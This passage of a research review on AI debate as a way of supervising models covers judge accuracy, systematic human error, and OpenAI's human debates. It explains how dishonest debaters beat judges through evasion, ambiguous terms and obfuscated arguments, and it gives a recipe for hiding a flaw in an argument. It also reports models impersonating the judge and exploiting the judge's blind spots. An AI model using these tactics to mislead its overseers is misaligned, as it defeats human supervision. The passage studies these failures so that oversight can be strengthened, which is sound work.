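The two studies disagree about whether model judges do better with debate than with consultancy. In the COVID-19 study, debate beat consultancy with every kind of model judge, and by 19 points with the small model Qwen2.5-7B. In Carro and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4 did no better with debate than with consultancy. A likely reason is that the COVID-19 debaters could quote sources, which gave the judge evidence it might not otherwise have had. Khan and colleagues' model judge, which could not see the story, also benefited from debate. The COVID-19 study also measured its model judges by comparing debate with consultancy, and a model that does better after debate may still do no better than it would have alone.

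GPT-4o was both the debater and the main model judge in that study, so the results provide little evidence about a weaker model supervising a stronger one.

### Making a model judge more like a person

Researchers can try to make model judges more like people. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, sex, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. With these personas, the model was right in 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. Without a persona, it was right in 69.8%, almost the same as the 70.1% for people.

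The paper presents this result as promising for supervision, and it is promising for getting correct answers. But it is a bad sign for using the model as a stand-in for people, because the personas moved the model's accuracy away from that of the people it was imitating.

Human and model judges also differed on individual verdicts. After debates, the model agreed with the human judge 67.9% of the time without a persona and 66.1% with one. Two judges who are both usually right will inevitably agree some of the time, and Goel and colleagues' similarity measure, $\kappa$, corrects for this.

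Two independent judges with accuracies of 70.1% and 69.8% would agree about 58% of the time. Observed agreement without a persona was 67.9%, so $\kappa$, which measures agreement beyond chance, is roughly $(0.679 - 0.580)/0.420 \approx 0.24$. With a persona, expected agreement rises to about 61% and $\kappa$ drops to about 0.12. On this rough calculation, the personas halved the model's agreement with people beyond chance in debates, but in consultancy they raised observed agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

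The results for the model without a persona also show why stand-ins shouldn't be judged by their averages. Its overall accuracy was within half a percentage point of people's, but it gave the same verdict as they did in only 68% of debates. That figure should be compared with how often two people with similar beliefs agree after the same debate, which might be close to 68% or well above it.

#### Training on human responses

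A more direct approach is to train a judge on human verdicts, as Arnesen, Rein and Michael did in 2024. Such a judge can learn how people respond to the debates in its training data. But the debaters keep changing as they are trained, and their later arguments may be unlike any that people have judged.

The largest test of this idea comes from psychology. Centaur is a language model trained on about ten million human responses from 160 experiments to predict behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested Centaur and several other models on moral judgments. Earlier research had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's across 464 short scenarios. Schröder and colleagues took 30 of these scenarios and changed a few words in each to alter its meaning.

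In one original scenario, a person cuts off a village elder's beard "to shame him". People gave this an average rating of −2.94, where negative numbers mean immoral, and GPT-4 gave it −3.9. When the wording changed to "to shave him", the human rating rose to 0.48, but GPT-4's barely changed, at −3.82. In another scenario, a person always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. People rated this 2.56, but −0.32 when the person put debts before food for their children. GPT-4's rating rose slightly, from 3.7 to 3.81. Schröder and colleagues report that even Centaur differed notably from people.

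*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared Centaur and four general-purpose models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. Players chose which potion to try to make and worked out its recipe by trial and error. People explored gradually, and their approaches varied. Most models either kept repeating one recipe that worked or did surprisingly badly, and repeated runs of the same model were much alike. Describing the human participants to the models, including that they were university students, made little difference.

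This evidence is indirect, because neither task is much like judging a debate. The 0.95 correlation shows that models can track average human judgments well on familiar material, but a stand-in for a human judge matters most on unfamiliar material. A debater that is rewarded for winning may well produce arguments that look sound but go wrong in a few words. In the reworded scenarios, people noticed such small changes in wording, while GPT-4 mostly did not. On other arguments, a model could notice an error that a person misses.

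Schröder and colleagues recommend checking models against human responses for every new application. They also cite a broader objection, that a researcher who has collected human data to validate the model could simply use those data instead. This objection is convincing for a single experiment but less so for a training run, where a few hundred human verdicts might validate a judge that then gives tens of thousands. However, researchers would have to repeat the check throughout training because the debaters change.

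### Errors that everyone shares

Asking more people does not remove systematic errors, where most people get the same questions wrong, and a majority vote can make these errors more frequent. If each judge independently has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of seven is right 29% of the time.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, looked for a debate protocol that tolerates such errors. He assumes that people are wrong on only a small share of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. If $H(x)$ is the human answer to question $x$, and $\mu$ describes how often each question comes up, the assumption is

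$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\left[H(x)\text{ is wrong}\right] \le \varepsilon.$$

In his protocol, one debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. Bob may choose a rule that picks out at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all questions and replace the human answers to those questions with whatever he likes. His replacements represent the worst set of human errors that the assumption allows.

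Suppose Alice argues that a bridge design is safe, and her whole case depends on people correctly judging that one load test was adequate. Bob can make her lose by reversing that judgment. If she also has calculations and records from similar bridges, she can win as long as Bob's rule for reversing judgments cannot cover everything she needs. If the debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives any errors of the permitted size.

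This protection may have too serious a drawback. A commenter on the post pointed out that the questions relevant to one topic may be a tiny fraction of all questions. Bob could then rewrite every answer that bears on the bridge and stay within his limit, and Alice would lose even though she was right.

It is also unclear which questions $\mu$ should describe. If it describes the questions people ordinarily meet, and people are wrong about 1% of those, trained debaters might learn to steer every debate into that 1%, where the judge would be wrong most of the time. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a similar danger for safety research done by AI systems, where optimisation leaves mistakes mainly in the places that human reviewers are least likely to check properly. Researchers could instead observe which questions trained debaters ask and define $\mu$ by those,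 but they would then have to assume that people are reliable on those questions, however strange they are.

The same commenter asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ without knowing the correct answers. One reply was to evaluate a sample of questions more thoroughly, for example by giving a team of experts plenty of time. Another was to raise $\varepsilon$ until the method stops making progress on useful tasks, then lower it slightly, so that the safety margin depends on how large an $\varepsilon$ the method can tolerate.

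In this theory, where a judge errs matters as much as how often, which is a problem for using models as stand-ins for people. In the COVID-19 debates, GPT-4o without a persona made about as many errors as people did, but evidently not the same ones. Debaters trained against such a judge would learn to exploit its errors. Even if an experiment with that judge showed that they had failed to do so, they might still be able to exploit people's errors easily.

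Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) examine the same threat in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. Carro and colleagues summarise the paper as showing that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and as arguing that a diverse jury might reduce the risk, though a larger jury will not help if its members share a bias. The results from the panels of Claude Sonnet 4 fit that prediction, and those from the mixed panels give it some support. But Voudouris and colleagues are concerned with the worst claims that a debater could steer a judge towards, whereas Carro and colleagues' debaters defended assigned statements and never learned from the verdicts. The results therefore cannot show whether a jury would withstand debaters that had practised finding its members' shared mistakes.

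## What studies played entirely by people still show

Studies that mix people and models already have human judges, so the case for also having people play the AI depends on what human debaters add. People can also practise beating the rules of a debate, as a group at OpenAI did for more than a year in 2019 and 2020. Most of the evidence comes from that work and from a few earlier, informal debates between computer scientists. Neither produced a usable accuracy figure, but both led researchers to change how debates work.

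### A question the judge misunderstood

One informal debate in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* was about whether the problem classes P and BPP are probably equal. P contains the problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time. BPP contains those that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it may toss coins and occasionally make a mistake. Two people who knew the subject argued in front of a layperson. They could point to a short definition on Wikipedia, but not to any page that answered the question. To avoid unintended cues, they wrote the transcript with very little input from the layperson and then showed it to several others.

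Even the layperson who had been present misunderstood the question and so believed the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking and never corrected this simple mistake. Keeping the judge nearly silent so that she would pick up fewer tells was probably part of the cause, because it also kept her from revealing what had confused her.

In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and the transcript went to a second set of judges who had not attended. The debaters argued over how fast a quantum computer can decide whether any input makes a given logic circuit output "true". The liar claimed that about $N^2$ steps are enough for a circuit with $N$ inputs, while the honest debater said the time probably grows exponentially. The judge asked what the two estimates meant and whether the algorithm had to be fast in every case.

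The liar then described an invented algorithm, and the honest debater asked exactly what it did at each step. The algorithm subtracted an amount from the amplitude of one quantum state and added the same amount to another's. Squared amplitudes are probabilities, so they must sum to 1. Amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8 are valid because $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$, but moving 0.1 from the larger to the smaller makes both 0.7, and their squares sum to only 0.98. The honest debater quoted one sentence from Wikipedia to establish the rule about probabilities, and every judge chose the honest side.

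Irving and Askell present the second transcript as an illustration, not as data. They acknowledge that tells may have reached the judge, because the judge had talked to the debaters. A mixed study could have revealed the first judge's confusion too, so this is only a modest argument for human debaters. The main benefit of using them was that someone could ask the loser what had gone wrong. The lesson about questions may not apply everywhere. Khan and colleagues later found that the judge's questions made no difference in debates about stories, perhaps because a layperson can easily understand the subject.

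### Playing to break the rules

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe OpenAI's human debates in the second half of 2019. They took questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The researchers first planned to collect many verdicts from crowd workers and compare them with baselines. But debate did not work reliably even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on it, so measuring its average benefit precisely seemed premature.

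The researchers switched to a cycle of running debates, finding out how the dishonest side could win, stating the problem precisely and changing the rules. They wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate.

Dishonest debaters did well at first by being evasive. When an opponent asked one whether an answer would still hold if the density of the ice varied, the debater stalled by pretending not to understand, then asked a new question. The researchers therefore introduced a stricter format in which each debater made a few short claims, the opponent objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with one disputed claim. The judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest claim.

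Short claims were often ambiguous, though. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The iceberg displaces more water only if "iceberg" means the ice alone, but the overflow follows only if it means the ice and the trapped air together. The debater could switch meanings depending on which part of the argument the opponent attacked.

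The researchers' remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made the claim. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose whichever meaning is convenient. The researchers couldn't copy a person, so they approximated this. If an answer surprised the opponent, the players could replay the debate from the original claim, or a teammate who had read only the debate up to that claim could answer instead.

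### An argument whose flaw neither side can find

The next problem came up when Barnes played both sides of a debate about whether water would squirt equally far from two pipes. She believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual-motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe would squirt further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. Under the rules, an argument counted as correct if the opponent couldn't find a flaw in it.

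In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, called this the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater constructs an argument for a conclusion that both debaters know is false, in such a way that neither knows which step is wrong. One of their examples uses a number so large that nobody has managed to factor it. The same thing can happen with 8,051 if the debaters have no practical way to find its factors:

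1. Both debaters run a test that can tell whether a number is prime without finding a factor. They learn that 8,051 is not prime.
2. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime because no number from 2 to 45 divides it and no number from 46 to 89 does. If both claims were true, this would be a valid proof, since a number that isn't prime must have a factor no larger than its square root.
3. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but not which. She guesses and challenges the range from 2 to 45.
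4. The dishonest debater splits that range in two, and she has to guess again. This continues until the judge can check the remaining numbers.
5. The judge finds no factor among them and decides for the dishonest debater.

$8{,}051 = 83 \times 97$, so the honest debater's first guess was wrong. If the only false claim is equally likely to be in either half each round, she reaches it after $k$ rounds with probability $2^{-k}$, which is 1 in 1,024 for ten rounds.

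A judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because an honest debater may also need one in which every step matters. A dishonest opponent can then insist that it contains a mistake. In both cases, one debater defends a long argument, the other claims that it contains an error but can't locate it, and the step that the judge checks looks fine. Barnes and Christiano began to write out honest arguments for two physics questions, and the arguments had already reached 20 to 30 steps when less than half of each was written. A judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a final step to favour the honest side on it.

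The prime number example probably wouldn't fool anyone for long, because the honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. In physics, an expert may have only a feeling that the opponent has set up the problem badly, a feeling that is hard to justify to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had studied.

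Their recipe is simple. To defend a false answer $F$, choose a relevant statement $A$ that is about 50% likely to be true, and make two claims:

$$A \qquad \text{and} \qquad A \Rightarrow F.$$

If $A$ is false, the first claim is wrong. If $A$ is true, the second is wrong, because a true statement cannot imply a false one. So exactly one claim is wrong, and the debater does not need to know which. Splitting each claim the same way gives four claims, one of them wrong, and so on.

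Irving and others had already pointed out that debate could fail when the best play requires too much computation. The human debates suggested that people can often create this situation in ordinary language, but the evidence is informal. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in these arguments, Barnes replied that nobody had tested this systematically. A better physicist might have been able to find some of them.

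### How theory has responded

One response is to have debaters write out the whole argument. An honest debater can then win without excessive computation in doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2024. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains the drawback that the version a person can judge may be far too long to produce, even when an AI system's own reasoning is short.

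*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) kept the division into subclaims but changed who has to find the mistake. After the estimator assigns a probability to each of the prover's subclaims, the prover picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The reward depends on the size of the error and on whether the prover got its direction right.

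Suppose there are eight subclaims, one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each a probability of $7/8$. If the prover says that an estimate is too low and the judge then checks that subclaim, the prover gains $1/8$ if it is true and loses $7/8$ if it is false. The expected gain is

$$\frac{7}{8} \times \frac{1}{8} - \frac{1}{8} \times \frac{7}{8} = 0.$$

Hiding the flaw no longer helps the prover, because the estimator can express uncertainty instead of having to guess where the flaw is.

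However, the estimator can also reject a correct argument by assigning slightly too low a probability to many of its steps. An honest prover therefore needs a stable argument. If each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion may change with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$, so a smaller $\rho$ means a more stable argument. In a chain of nine necessary steps, any one error can change the conclusion, so $\rho = 9$. If the conclusion is instead that most of nine studies support a drug, and six do, then at least two of those six must be wrong to change it, so $\rho = 3$.

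The theorem guarantees an honest prover an expected reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ in an argument with $d$ levels of splitting. With two levels, this minimum is $1/27$ for arguments as stable as the drug example but only $1/729$ for chains of nine steps. Fragile arguments would therefore provide a much weaker training signal. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using proof-checking software for mathematical subclaims and debate for less exact evidence.

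The guarantee against dishonest provers doesn't depend on stability, but it may require a lot of computation. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims per round, which is 4,096 for four subclaims and about 134 million for nine. The proof also constructs the estimator using the correct answers, which nobody would have in practice, so training would have to find a good estimator another way. In the July 2026 version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the definition of stability to correct an error in the main theorem. The misaligned incentives that Guan and Hou reported also leave the protocol's practical value in doubt.

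### What a 2026 model could do instead

OpenAI's players tried both to win and to find out how the rules failed. Models can also find ways to win that the designers did not intend. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, solvers learned to impersonate the judge, which people debating physics might never have tried. Training can test far more strategies than a small group of people can, but it rewards a model for winning, not for working out why it won. An exploit that relies on one judge's tendency to favor long text may reveal little about the rules. The ambiguity about the iceberg, however, could help a dishonest debater against many judges.

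Someone could ask a 2026 model to look for such weaknesses, describe them and propose new rules. It could probably do at least some of this, but there seems to be no published comparison with human players. The fairest test would be to give the model and human players the 2019 rules and see whether the model finds the same problems.

Human players can also explain their choices afterwards. These explanations mattered most for obfuscated arguments, where every step may look reasonable in the transcript. In the debate about the pipes, Barnes could report that she knew the conclusion was wrong and had looked for the flaw without finding it. If an honest model had lost the same debate, researchers might have concluded that it was bad at physics.

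A model can also give an explanation, but it may not be faithful in the sense that Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested. People's explanations are sometimes unreliable too, and researchers can't rerun a person. They could show the same argument to a hundred fresh copies of a model, tell each one that the conclusion is false, and count how many find the mistake. That would be better evidence than one player's recollection, and it would provide the systematic test that was missing in 2020.

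The weakest remaining argument for using human players is that, unlike models, they haven't been trained to be honest or to write in a company's house style. This was a good argument in 2023, when GPT-4 struggled to deceive judges. But many human experts are also in the habit of being honest, and judging by Kenton and colleagues' critic, training can overcome that habit in models, at least in mathematics.

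### Why failures among people are more informative than successes

Skilled dishonest debaters are hard to find. In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* asked for volunteers who knew physics, were "very good at argumentation and deception" and believed that a dishonest strategy should win. OpenAI offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters, ideally for at least five hours a week over two months. Michael and colleagues later partly solved this problem by hiring students from a debating team, but they tested only one kind of task, as *Empirical Progress on Debate* notes.

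Suitable judges were also scarce. Many crowd workers were inattentive or reasoned poorly, so OpenAI accepted only people who answered all five reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. This kept judges who could follow an argument but did not already know the answer. Amplification needs even more people than debate. Barnes told Filan (2021) that a tree with 30 parts would need 30 people, whereas a debate needs two debaters and a judge.

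With so few participants, it is much easier to discover that a method fails than to establish that it works. Suppose OpenAI wanted to be 95% confident that its judges were right more than 90% of the time. It would need 29 correct verdicts in a row from independent debates, because

$$0.9^{29} \approx 0.047.$$

If judges got three of the first five debates wrong, that would be strong evidence that the method falls short of the 90% accuracy target, because a method that met the target would do that badly less than 1% of the time.

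More debates would reduce this uncertainty, but they wouldn't reveal strategies that no human player can think of. In *Writeup*, Barnes and colleagues say that even a format that survived every attack they could devise might fail against debaters with superhuman skill. A format might also succeed only because human debaters show signs that they are lying. Barnes told Filan that she did not expect human tests to provide strong assurance. She hoped for rules backed by reasons why whole classes of dishonest strategies cannot work.

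A failure among people does not always carry over to machines either. The loss in the debate about P and BPP came from a misunderstanding that one question might have cleared up, and an inattentive judge can ruin any format. A failure is more worrying when researchers can explain how the dishonest side won without relying on the players being human. Obfuscated arguments meet this condition if the honest debater cannot locate the error. A more capable honest debater could find flaws that Barnes could not, but an equally capable opponent could hide flaws in a larger argument.

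Barnes also suspected that people are not naturally very good at constructing such arguments, so human debates may understate how often the problem would arise between machines. Human players also cannot show what a model has learned from its training data, or whether a debate could bring that knowledge out. Barnes and Christiano thought that experiments with models, or theory, would probably be better for studying when to trust such knowledge.
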